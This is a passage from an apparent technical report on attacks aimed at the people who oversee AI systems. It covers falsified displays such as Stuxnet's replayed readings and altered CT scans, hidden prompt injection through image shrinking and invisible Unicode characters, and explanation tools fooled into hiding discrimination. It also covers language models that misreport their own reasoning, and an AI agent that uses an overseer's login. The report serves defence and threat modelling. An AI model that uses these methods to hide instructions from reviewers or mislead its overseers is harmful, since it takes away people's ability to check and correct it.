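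Stuxnet's later attack, on the centrifuges' speed, was simpler and did not use the replay, though many accounts say it did. It raised the speed by a third for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop before speeding them up again. During these changes, it suspended the normal control program, so nothing updated the stored speed readings. Any display would have kept showing the last value, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. But the software could not alter the sound of the centrifuges, and Langner notes that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

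Langner had no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. His analysis is good evidence of what its makers designed it to do, but not of how the operators reacted.

### False information and missing information

The attackers who struck Polish energy facilities on 29 December 2025 took information away instead of falsifying it. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says they damaged controllers at at least 30 wind and solar farms, which cut the sites off from the local grid operators. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely. At some sites the attackers also wiped the computers that displayed the substation's status. An undamaged display would probably have been little help, because it got its data from the controller the attackers had disabled.

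MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public threat catalogue, covers the Polish attacks and similar ones on US water utilities in 2026. In the US attacks, someone changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers, and the utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers. A separate entry, MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulation of View*, covers false information.

People usually notice when information goes missing, and they can then phone the site, send someone to look or put the process into a safe state. People shown false information have no reason to do any of this. With Stuxnet's frozen speed readings, current information was missing but a display would have looked normal. Showing the age of each reading, and blanking readings that are too old, would make such a loss obvious unless the attacker could also falsify the time.

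People who notice a loss may still misunderstand it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a smaller heat and power plant where a steam turbine stopped that morning. Contractors' engineers were at the plant for maintenance, so the staff blamed them and reported the stoppage only for information. The staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30, but the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10. Resetting the controllers kept the outage short, and customers lost neither heat nor power, but the resets erased the controllers' logs.

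In the moderation service, a reviewer can put a case on hold if they see an empty box where the post's image should be, but will clear the post if they see a harmless image instead. The service should therefore never close a case automatically because something failed to load, since that would approve the post with information missing.

### Where falsification can happen

An attacker can falsify the underlying record, the way software renders it, a summary or explanation of it, or a source cited in support. Each needs a different check:

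| What is false | What the person sees | What is true | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying record | A lung scan with no tumour | The patient has a tumour that someone has erased from the file | A signature made by the scanner, or a new scan |
| Visual rendering | An ordinary picture or sentence | The model also receives hidden text | A view of exactly what the model received |
| Summary or explanation | "This decision was based on income" | The model used race | A comparison of the model's real decisions across groups |
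| Cited source | A reference that seems to support the answer | The page is fabricated, or does not support the answer | The original page, and a publisher that did its own research |

### Altered medical scans

The clearest evidence on falsified records comes from medicine. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues trained AI models to add lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 complete scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. Of the 20 unaltered scans, ten showed cancer and ten were healthy.

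| Scans | Readings by the three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 30 | 0 |
| Real cancer, unaltered | 30 | 1 |
| Tumours added | 90 | 89 |
| Tumours removed | 90 | 81 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans and 170 in 180 readings of altered ones. They thought all the patients with added tumours needed follow-up, and a third of them needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise where the researchers had removed a tumour.

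An AI screening program did no better, diagnosing cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missing it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. A hospital that used the program as a second opinion would have gained almost nothing, because the program read the same altered files.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removed ones, and the radiologists also mistook some genuine findings for fakes. Three radiologists are a small sample, but they agreed closely. The study also tested whether the doctor reaches the wrong diagnosis, which is what matters most to a patient.

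In 2019 this attack required specially trained models. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image-editing models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-Image, to make 60,000 altered X-rays, brain scans and eye photographs. They used the images to train software to detect forgeries. They do not report how clinicians would read them.

Most newer studies with clinicians test whether they can tell if an image is genuine, which radiologists seldom have reason to ask at work. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first rated image quality without knowing the study's purpose. Only seven of the 17 realised that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). After the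 researchers told them, they classified 75% of images correctly in one set and 70% in another. Guessing would give 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better.

Other studies give broadly similar figures. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the three specialists tested were right about 69% to 74% of the time. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study in which accuracy ranged from 70% for CT scans to 91% for X-rays.

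Forgeries based on a real image are harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two general-purpose models produce X-rays showing a particular disease. Four radiologists spotted 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real healthy X-ray. They also called 7.6% of genuine X-rays fake.

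That false-alarm rate would make visual inspection impractical in a hospital. If 100 of 100,000 X-rays were forgeries of the harder kind, radiologists would, at these rates, flag 34 of the forgeries and about 7,600 genuine images, so only about one flag in 225 would be correct. They would probably flag fewer images at work, both forged and genuine, because four-fifths of the images in the experiment were synthetic, which may have made them suspicious.

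Comparing images helped the radiologists much more. When they saw a forgery they had missed beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease, they identified it as the forgery 82% of the time. Hospitals often have an earlier scan of the same patient, which might be a useful comparison, although the study used other patients' X-rays. An attacker with access to the archive could also alter the earlier scan.

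Automatic detectors are more accurate in published tests. Li and colleagues' detector was 90% to 96% accurate on the images that the three specialists judged, but its accuracy fell to 87% on eye images from a generator that was new to it. A detector can still give a useful warning, but checking a digital signature made when the scanner captured the image would give better evidence of tampering.

### One file, two views

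A reviewer and a model can receive different content from the same file. Many AI services shrink large images before passing them to the model. Shrinking blends or discards pixels, so an attacker can design an image in which text appears only at the smaller size. A reviewer who looks at the full-size image won't see the text that the model receives.

Xiao and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to attack image classifiers in 2019. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used it to pass hidden instructions to several of Google's Gemini products. Google replied that the attack on its command-line tool required a setting that is off by default, and that it would add a clearer warning for people who turn it on. Trail of Bits recommended that developers avoid shrinking images, or show users what the model will receive.

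The text a reviewer sees can also differ from the text a model reads. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most programs do not display but that a model can read. A sentence that looks harmless to a reviewer may therefore contain further instructions for the model. In 2024, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that involved such characters. In tests by the security company FireTail, which BleepingComputer reported in October 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude filtered out hidden text, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Google declined to treat the problem as a security flaw, saying that it depended on deceiving the user. These products may have changed since.

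In the moderation service, a mismatch could cause the classifier to give a low score to a post that users can see is harmful. A reviewer who opens the post would see the harm but not the reason for the low score. The reviewer might then attribute the error to a poor classifier, and the service would miss the attack.

Attackers can also deceive people who approve actions. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after falsifying what the people approving a transfer saw.

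### Explanations that misreport a decision

The persuasive explanations discussed earlier made wrong answers look right. An explanation can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even if the answer is right.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could hide discrimination from an auditor. LIME and SHAP are tools that explain a model's decision by altering details of the case many times and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered cases don't resemble real data. The researchers built models that used race or gender to decide realistic cases and an irrelevant factor to decide artificial ones. The tools often reported the irrelevant factor as the reason for the decision, although the deception was less effective against SHAP.

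The developer may not even have to change the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) wrote simple rules that summarised a model's bail decisions. The model used race and gender, but some of the summaries replaced these with details that correlated with them. People with legal expertise were far more willing to trust the model when they saw those summaries. The summaries predicted the model's decisions well, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

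Later researchers made the first kind of deception easier to detect. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) developed methods for detecting when a model treats an explanation tool's test cases differently from other inputs, and for getting a more faithful explanation of such a model. But Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that better tools cannot solve the whole problem, because many explanations can fit the same decision, and a company whose interests conflict with those of the person affected can choose the one that suits it. Their argument seems right for any explanation the developer controls, including those in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment.

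An auditor can avoid the problem by examining decisions instead of explanations. The models that Slack and colleagues built had to discriminate in real cases to have any effect, so comparing their real decisions about otherwise similar people of different races would reveal the discrimination, whatever the explanation tool reported. The auditor would need enough cases from a source that the developer cannot edit.

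Language models also give false accounts of their reasoning without any tampering. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, when a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

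Descriptions of evidence can also be wrong. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews a study in which GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, reported findings that were not in the image 258 times in 412 responses. Current models are much better, but ordinary errors of this kind make attacks harder to recognize, because a reviewer who catches a false summary may assume it was an accident.

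### Sources that an attacker has written

A citation appears to let people check an answer for themselves. The dermatology study described earlier showed that a seemingly supportive citation can strongly affect physicians. An attacker can exploit this by publishing pages for models to find and cite.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites in 33% of their responses. Some chatbots cited the network's articles. A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of responses and references to such sites in 8%. NewsGuard had built its questions around claims the network was spreading, which may explain much of the difference. The later study found that chatbots mostly cited these sites on subjects with little reliable coverage.

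A person can open the cited page to check that it exists and supports the answer. This check is not enough if the attacker wrote the page or if other sites copied it. The person then needs to find a publisher that did its own reporting or research, and there may not be one for an obscure subject.

### Making the display match reality

For approvals, the most direct remedy is to show the exact action that will take place. The software should build the description from the command it will run, not from the AI agent's account of that command, and should cancel the approval if anything changes afterwards. Under European rules for online payments, for example, the customer must see the amount and the recipient, and the approval is valid only for those details.

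A person can read the exact command and still not understand what it will do, as with the set-up script mentioned earlier. The display should also show the command's effects, such as which files will change and who will receive a message. If the software can't predict these, it can run the action on a copy first or limit what the action can do.

A service can prevent mismatches between what people and models see by giving both the same standard version of each item. The moderation service would shrink an image once, remove hidden characters from the text, and send the result to the classifier and the reviewer. But removing every hidden character would damage legitimate posts, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them, as do the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Showing a visible symbol wherever a suspicious character occurs would do less damage. Reviewers also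 need to see the post as users see it, so the service should show them both versions if they differ.

Marking untrusted text helps people distinguish their own system's text from text written by outsiders. For example, the review screen could put all text from a post inside a coloured border that the post's author cannot imitate. Developers also mark untrusted text for models. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that a marking method called spotlighting cut the success rate of hidden instructions from over 50% to below 2%. But in October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences, including spotlighting, by adapting their attacks to each one. Marking text takes little effort and is worth doing, but a service should not rely on it to stop a model from following hostile instructions. Reviewers may also stop noticing a border that they see all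 day.

Digital signatures protect records. The scanner or sensor computes a code from the data and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the data has not changed since. Mirsky and colleagues noted that the standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures, but they had not seen a hospital use them. CERT Polska found that some of the damaged controllers in Poland could verify the signature on new software, but nobody had turned the feature on. A flaw in the feature would have let an attacker bypass it even if it had been on.

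A signature cannot prove that the data was true when the device signed it. It also fails if an attacker steals the signing key, as happened with the certificates Stuxnet used to pass as legitimate software. A signature alone would not have stopped Stuxnet from replaying the 21 seconds of readings, because those readings were genuine. Each signed reading would also need a time or serial number so that the control program could reject old ones.

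In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed another defence against replays. The control system makes small random changes to the process and checks that the sensor readings respond. Recorded readings do not reflect these changes, so the check can reveal a replay. The random changes make control slightly less precise, which an operator of fragile equipment might not accept.

### A second channel, not a second screen

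A second display fed by the same data protects against a broken monitor but adds almost nothing against falsification. Call *f* the chance that an attacker can falsify the main source of data, and *c* the chance that an attacker who has done so can also falsify the second source. The chance that the overseer sees two false sources that agree is

*f × c*

If both displays use the same data, *c* is 1 and the second display leaves the risk at *f*. Suppose *f* is 10%. A separate sensor with its own network and passwords might reduce *c* to 5% and the combined risk to 0.5%. But if the attacker can use the same stolen password on both networks, *c* is close to 1 again. CERT Polska learned that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so physically separate equipment may be less independent than it looks.

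Agreement between two displays can do harm if it makes the overseer more confident. In the 2019 study, the radiologists and the AI screening program largely agreed on the altered scans. A doctor who didn't know that both relied on the same file might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

An extra channel can also give attackers a way in. Substations in Poland often use cellular routers as a backup, or sometimes main, link to the grid company. CERT Polska traced the attack on the smaller heat and power plant back through one of these routers at a wind farm. The attacker used the router to enter a private mobile network that connected many sites, and found a controller at the plant that still had its default password. A channel intended only for checking should therefore be one-way, so that it cannot carry commands back. MITRE ATT&CK recommends that backup channels use different technologies,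 so that one flaw does not disable them all.

The second channel helps only if someone compares it with the first and knows what to do when they disagree. Even untampered sensors will sometimes differ, and a service that raises an alarm over every small difference will produce the alarm fatigue described earlier. Plants can set a tolerance based on how far their instruments normally drift apart, though an attacker who stays within it will escape notice.

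In the moderation service, a separate program could open a sample of posts from outside the company's network, as an ordinary user would, and compare them with what reviewers saw. If it checks 50 randomly chosen posts a day, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one falsified post within a week when an attacker falsifies one reviewed post in 100, but only about a 3% chance when the attacker falsifies one in 10,000. The service should therefore use most of these checks on posts that could do serious harm, and run them soon after the reviewer's decision, before the author has time to edit the post.

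## What AI threat catalogues say about people, and why it is so little

The main AI threat catalogues mention most of the four attacks described so far, but often only in a sentence or two of an entry about the model. They cover people who use chatbots and AI agents better than people who review a classifier's flags, and they treat corrupted labels almost entirely as a problem with the data, not with the people who produce it.

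### Five catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most academic of these catalogues, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025, AI 100-2e2025). It indexes 23 numbered types of attack on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains ATLAS, a database of attack techniques against AI-enabled systems. Version 2026.07 (MITRE, 2026) includes changes up to 31 July 2026. New versions come out monthly, so some details may have changed since.

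OWASP has three relevant lists. One is the 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications. Another, *Agentic AI* (2025), is version 1.1 of a longer guide and describes 17 threats to AI agents. It came out in December 2025, the same month as the third list, a shorter top ten for agentic applications that is dated 2026.

In some entries a person is the target, because the attacker wants them to make a wrong decision. In others the person is a way in, as when a supervisor clicks a link and gives away a password. A person can also be an obstacle whom the attacker must keep from noticing an attack on the model. An entry that treats people only as obstacles describes how attackers hide, but not how to protect a reviewer's judgement.

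| Catalogue | Exploiting automation bias | Overloading reviewers | Corrupting labellers and reviewers | Falsifying what people see | The person appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 (March 2025) | None in the index | None in the index | Data poisoning, whatever its cause | None in the index | A user whose information may leak |
| ATLAS 2026.07 (July 2026) | Partly, in AML.T0067 | Yes, in AML.T0046 | Altered labels; also phishing and impersonation | Partly: false citations, hidden text, edited chat histories | Target, route of entry and obstacle |
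| OWASP top ten for language-model applications (2025) | Overreliance, under misinformation | No entry | Data poisoning | Partly: hidden instructions | A user who may be misled; an approver who prevents harm |
| OWASP agentic threats 1.1 (December 2025) | Yes, in T15 | Yes, in T10 | No entry | Partly, in T10 and T15 | Target; also an approver who prevents harm |
| OWASP top ten for agentic applications (2026) | Yes, in ASI09 | No entry of its own | No entry | Partly, in ASI09 | Target, and the one who takes the harmful final step |

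The table overstates coverage for the moderation service, because the service's classifier is predictive AI. OWASP wrote its three lists for language models and agents built on them, and MITRE marks AML.T0067 as relevant only to generative and agentic AI. So if a reviewer takes a classifier's low score as proof that a post is harmless, no entry in the automation-bias column formally applies.

### Output that looks trustworthy

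In AML.T0067, MITRE describes an attacker who uses prompts to make parts of a language model's answer look trustworthy. The attacker may change the answer's tone, links, suggested next steps, details of a retrieved document, or citations. According to MITRE, this helps the attacker keep operating without the user noticing, but the attacker may also manipulate the user into taking certain actions, so the user is both an obstacle and a target.

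A sub-entry on citations distinguishes wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations of material the attacker supplied. The last kind is the hardest to catch, because a person who opens the source will find that it exists and supports the answer. The dermatology study described earlier suggests that a citation that appears to support an answer can sway even physicians. The sub-entry is only two sentences long and includes no such evidence.

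MITRE grades both entries "Demonstrated". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines this grade as meaning that a technique has been shown to be effective in a realistic demonstration or in an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. A technique could get this grade because a model displayed a false citation, even if nobody measured how many people believed it.

MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects both involve, such as files and messages. D3FEND has pages for MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, *Citations* and *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* (which covers flooding reviewers), but none of these pages lists any objects, so none leads to a countermeasure. Each page invites contributions, so the lists may be empty only because nobody has filled them in yet. ATLAS also keeps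 its own list of mitigations, separate from its techniques.

### Flooding and manipulating overseers

The ATLAS entry on flooding, AML.T0046, dates from 2021. An older copy held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers only junk data that causes extra detections for analysts to review. MITRE has since expanded the entry to include attackers who make AI agents produce large numbers of minor events, or actions that need a person's approval.

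Both versions of the entry describe the harm as wasted time. In the earlier example of 800 false flags, the greater harm was that reviewers never opened most of the correctly flagged posts. A defender who ranked threats by the harm described in the entry would probably place this one too low.

OWASP gives more detail in T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", whose three scenarios cover parts of three different attacks, although its name suggests only overload. In the first, the attacker gives reviewers too many tasks, too little time and complicated decisions, until they approve things in a hurry. In the second, the attacker tampers with the review screen to hide important information. In the third, the attacker introduces inconsistencies until people stop trusting the system, much as in the bird-identification experiment by Lu and colleagues.

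T15, "Human Manipulation", has two scenarios. In one, an attacker uses hidden instructions to make an office assistant replace a supplier's bank details, and the user pays the wrong account. In the other, the assistant tells the user to click a malicious link that it presents as a security update. The measures that OWASP lists beside T15 all act on the agent. They monitor its behaviour, restrict its tools, limit its ability to show links, and filter manipulated answers. These may well stop some attacks. If one gets through, the user could still avoid the loss by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, but the list includes no such check.

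OWASP covers both threats in one set of recommendations, Playbook 5. It advises organisations to approve low-risk actions automatically, rank the rest by risk, limit notifications and share the work among reviewers. These measures fit the evidence on overload reasonably well. OWASP also suggests recording when reviewers override the AI and looking for decisions that change from refusal to approval under suspicious conditions, which could help expose bribed reviewers as well as tired ones.

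Other parts of the playbook are weaker. OWASP recommends AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster, but Fan and colleagues found that explanations can also keep a wrong answer credible. If a risk score orders the queue, the attacker can manipulate that too. One T10 scenario involves a falsified review screen, but the playbook has no measure for checking the screen against an independent source.

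The step for identifying manipulation of people checks whether the agent's goals have changed and counts how often the agent tries to change them. Both measures also appear in Playbook 1, which is about protecting the agent's reasoning. Neither would detect that a user had come to believe something false.

ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", deals with automation bias more directly than any other entry in OWASP's shorter list. It describes how an agent can persuade someone to carry out the harmful final step, so that the records show the person's decision but little of the agent's influence. Its examples include invented explanations and a preview that secretly has side effects. OWASP recommends keeping previews separate from actions, making risky recommendations look different and asking for explicit confirmation. The first recommendation resembles the earlier advice on approval displays.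 Explicit confirmation needs more care because every extra request adds to the load described in T10.

### What the industrial catalogue includes

MITRE gives operators much more attention in ATT&CK for ICS, its catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems. Five of its entries concern what operators can see or which alarms they receive:

| Entry | What the attacker does in a plant | A possible equivalent in the moderation service |
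|---|---|---|
| Denial of View | Temporarily prevents operators from seeing the state of the plant | The review screen stops working for an hour |
| Loss of View | Causes a lasting loss that staff must repair on site | The server that supplies posts to reviewers needs rebuilding |
| Manipulation of View | Changes the information that operators receive | Reviewers see a harmless version of a harmful post |
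| Alarm Suppression | Stops alarms from reaching operators | The classifier flags a post, but the flag never enters the queue |
| Modify Alarm Settings | Changes settings to prevent alerts | Someone with a supervisor's login raises the classifier's threshold |

The catalogue separates temporary from lasting losses because they require different responses. Operators can wait out a temporary loss, but a lasting one may require someone to restart equipment or run it by hand. The catalogue also separates missing information from false information, and this distinction matters even more, for the reasons given earlier.

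These definitions come from an edition before version 20, which appeared on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has 78 industrial techniques and drops some older ones.

The industrial catalogue has gaps too. MITRE mentions flooding operators with alarms only briefly, in an entry on unauthorised messages, where it notes that an attacker may trigger alarms to misdirect staff. The five entries describe interference with information, so they would not cover an operator who has accurate information but has been bribed.

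MITRE probably included these entries because a plant's safety clearly depends on its operators, and attacks such as Stuxnet had already falsified the operators' readings. Content reviewers also depend on what their screens show, but they are easier to overlook in a catalogue about classifiers.

### Why the AI catalogues leave so much out

NIST's catalogue covers people so little mostly because of how it defines its field. Vassilev and colleagues describe the field as studying attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Bribing a reviewer exploits the reviewer's need for money, and flooding the review queue exploits the limited hours in a shift. Neither fits that definition, even if it defeats the same system.

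They also classify an attacker's goals by which property of the system the attacker wants to violate, such as availability, integrity or the privacy of its data. If an attacker raises only the reviewers' miss rate, the moderation service loses integrity but the classifier stays as accurate as before. Vassilev and colleagues note that "system" can sometimes refer to a wider organisation or social setting, so their vocabulary could describe this attack, but their index has no entry for it.

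Limited scope is a poor explanation for how little ATLAS covers people, because MITRE defines an attacker's possible impact broadly. The definition includes eroding confidence in an AI system and altering business processes so that they appear normal but serve the attacker. A campaign to make reviewers clear harmful posts would easily fit this definition. One entry, AML.T0031, already covers attackers who degrade a model's performance until people lose confidence in it.

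The need for evidence may matter more. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the database as based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. MITRE also has a lower grade, "Feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting, and AML.T0046 is in the catalogue with that grade. Some attacks known mainly from psychology experiments could probably be added with the same grade, supported by experiments such as the one by Lu and colleagues described earlier.

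A shortage of people looking for such evidence is a more likely cause, although this is an inference that none of the catalogues state. Vassilev and colleagues based their catalogue partly on a review of the research literature. Fan and colleagues found that very few papers on adversarial examples deal meaningfully with human factors, so a catalogue compiled from that literature will have the same gap.

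ATLAS relies partly on contributions from companies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for helping to expand ATLAS. Most are banks, security companies or technology firms, and none is mainly a labelling or moderation contractor. Companies tend to report the attacks they see. A bank's security team may never meet the people who labelled the data for its models, so it may not see attacks on them.

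The grades can also make attacks on people look less serious than they are. MITRE grades phishing with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video of a person) as "Feasible", although its entry lists several real incidents, including a reported loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. This may be because the top grade, "Realized", requires a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system, and deceiving a finance employee might not count. Or MITRE may not have updated the grade, since its general entry on phishing is graded "Realized". ATLAS now lets users filter entries to prioritize the best-evidenced threats, but anyone who filters for "Realized" will miss this entry, as well as AML.T0046 and AML.T0067.

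The catalogues openly leave general threats to other lists. OWASP's agentic guide excludes threats that are not specific to agents and refers readers to OWASP's other lists, ATLAS and NIST. MITRE includes phishing and impersonation in ATLAS, but labels them as threats to ordinary business systems and links them to matching entries in ATT&CK. This is sensible for an attack like the one on Twitter's staff, in which the callers wanted passwords and would have used the same methods at a company without AI.

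It works less well for automation bias and overloaded review queues. These weaknesses often exist because an organisation has people use or review a model's output, so there is little reason for a general list of network attacks to cover them.

Catalogues may also say little about human weaknesses because these depend too much on the workplace to fit in a general list. The same flood of flags might overwhelm three reviewers on a night shift and barely trouble a team of 50. But the effect of an attack on a model also depends on where an organisation uses it, and catalogues still include those attacks. An entry can handle this problem as the industrial entry Manipulation of View does, by describing what the attacker does to the information without predicting how a particular operator will react. The plant's own staff can then work out the consequences.

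### Whether the gap matters

Coverage has grown considerably since the start of 2025. MITRE added AML.T0067 and its sub-entry on citations that March. In September it added an entry on changing an agent's configuration, which can include switching off the requirement for human approval. In October it added one on editing a user's chat history to hide an attack. ASI09 followed in December, and the entry on phishing with deepfakes in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the collaboration that began in 2024.

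The trend is not uniform. Overreliance was a separate entry in an earlier edition of OWASP's top ten for language-model applications, but in the 2025 edition it is part of the entry on misinformation. Most of the new coverage also concerns language models and agents, so it is of little use to people who review the output of an ordinary classifier.

A fair objection is that the catalogues should be judged together. Cunningham and Dotter call traditional cybersecurity models essential, though insufficient for AI, and OWASP expects readers to use several guides. Someone defending the moderation service could look up flooding in ATLAS, falsified displays in the industrial catalogue and manipulation in OWASP. Together, the three catalogues cover each of the four attacks at least in part.

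However, a defender who had never considered a falsified review screen would be unlikely to search a catalogue about power stations, and OWASP's references point only to ATLAS and NIST. A defender who did find the entry would still have to adapt it from valves and gauges to posts and flags, which is easy to do but also easy to overlook.

A complete list would also be hard to use. ATLAS already had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. OWASP's agentic guide does not follow a formal threat-modelling method, partly because such methods can deter newcomers, and a list with hundreds of entries could deter them too. But far fewer entries would fill the gap. The industrial catalogue uses five to cover what operators see. AI catalogues could adapt those five and add one on misplaced trust in any model's output, including a classifier's score, and one on bribing, threatening or deceiving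 labellers and reviewers.

Labellers are the clearest omission. MITRE's entry on data poisoning, AML.T0020, covers altered labels and manipulated feedback, and the NIST index includes several kinds of data poisoning. These entries help a defender ask whether the data is corrupt, but not who could approach a labeller, how many labellers would have to cooperate, or whether a labeller who receives a threat can report it safely. Random assignment protects a small pool of labellers much less than a large one, so a defender can't estimate the risk without knowing the pool's size.

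The catalogues also rarely connect attacks on people with the defences that depend on those people. OWASP recommends human approval for an agent's financial, medical and administrative actions, and a human check before high-privilege code runs. It also warns in T10 that an attacker can overwhelm the person who gives these approvals. But those recommendations appear in Playbook 3, which OWASP does not list as relevant to T10, while the advice on overload is in Playbook 5.

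Suppose an approver can examine 60 requests a day and already receives 50. Following Playbook 3 might add 40 more. The approver would then have time for only 60 of 90 requests, so a third would go unexamined or be approved carelessly, even without an attacker. Rules meant to strengthen the organisation's defences would have weakened all of them. Catalogues could help prevent this by marking every defence that needs a human decision, so that a defender can add up the work before adopting it.

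### The same division in European law

The EU's AI Act separates human error from attacks in a similar way. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

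Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence by itself. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias in advance had no effect on errors of omission. Article 14 requires more than awareness, since overseers must also be able to override and stop the system. But its text is about honest mistakes and doesn't mention anyone who deliberately exploits them.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list doesn't include attacks on the people who oversee these systems.

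The law still covers some attacks on people. Bribing a labeller to poison training data falls under Article 15, which covers data poisoning by any method. Falsifying a review screen might count as exploiting a vulnerability to alter a system's use, at least if the screen is part of the system. A flood of genuine-looking reports is harder to fit into the article, because the attacker may be using the reporting tool as intended. It is up to regulators and courts to decide how far the general wording reaches, but a cautious provider would guard against these attacks without waiting for a decision.

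Article 14 has one rule that could protect against a corrupt overseer. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. One bribed reviewer could not confirm a false match alone, but the second check adds little if both people see the same falsified image.

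Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many older guides give only the original date, so providers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text. The Act does not list ordinary content moderation as a high-risk use, so neither article would normally bind the moderation service. Its supervisor would have to decide to protect the reviewers without that obligation.

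## Threat modelling and human reliability analysis applied to overseers

To protect overseers, a defender needs elements of two methods that start from a particular workplace and the people in it, rather than from a list of known attacks. Security engineers use threat modelling to work out how an attacker could reach each part of a system and what damage would follow. Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often an honest person will get a task wrong.

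### Oversight drawn as software

Ditz and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, published a threat model of human oversight in September 2025. They treat oversight as a computer application, which lets them apply standard security methods to it.

The first step is a data-flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom. The overseers, who would be the reviewers in the moderation service, have the most connections. They receive data from the AI system and can correct or stop it. They also receive reports from users, instructions from superiors and guidelines from an external advisory board. The oversight software, such as the review screen, helps them decide.

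The next step is to mark privilege boundaries, the lines where one side has more rights than the other. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege. Data that crosses such a line deserves scrutiny, because it may let someone with fewer rights influence someone with more. The diagram has five boundaries. One separates users from the AI system, and the other four separate the overseers from the users, the AI system, the superiors and the advisory board.

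The diagram shows no boundary between the overseers and their own software, so a defender who studied only the boundaries could overlook a falsified review screen. It also routes the AI system's data through the overseer to the software, whereas a content reviewer usually sees only what the software displays. Ditz and colleagues considered sending the data straight to the software and correctly concluded that this would not add a boundary crossing, but the layout they chose makes it harder to see how much a reviewer depends on the screen.

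The model has three entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login and superiors' access. It also lists nine assets to protect. The overseers' login details and data about users are classed as "physical", although both are information. The other seven are abstract. Three are the usual aims of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and four are the requirements for effective oversight described earlier. Adding those four is the most useful step in the model, because it lets a defender record harm to a reviewer's judgement even when every computer is working.

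### Six types of threat

Ditz and colleagues look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist from 1999 whose name comes from the initials of six threat types:

| Type | What the attacker does | An example from the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Someone, or an AI agent pursuing its own goals, uses an overseer's login |
| Tampering | Changes data or how the system behaves | Someone poisons the training data |
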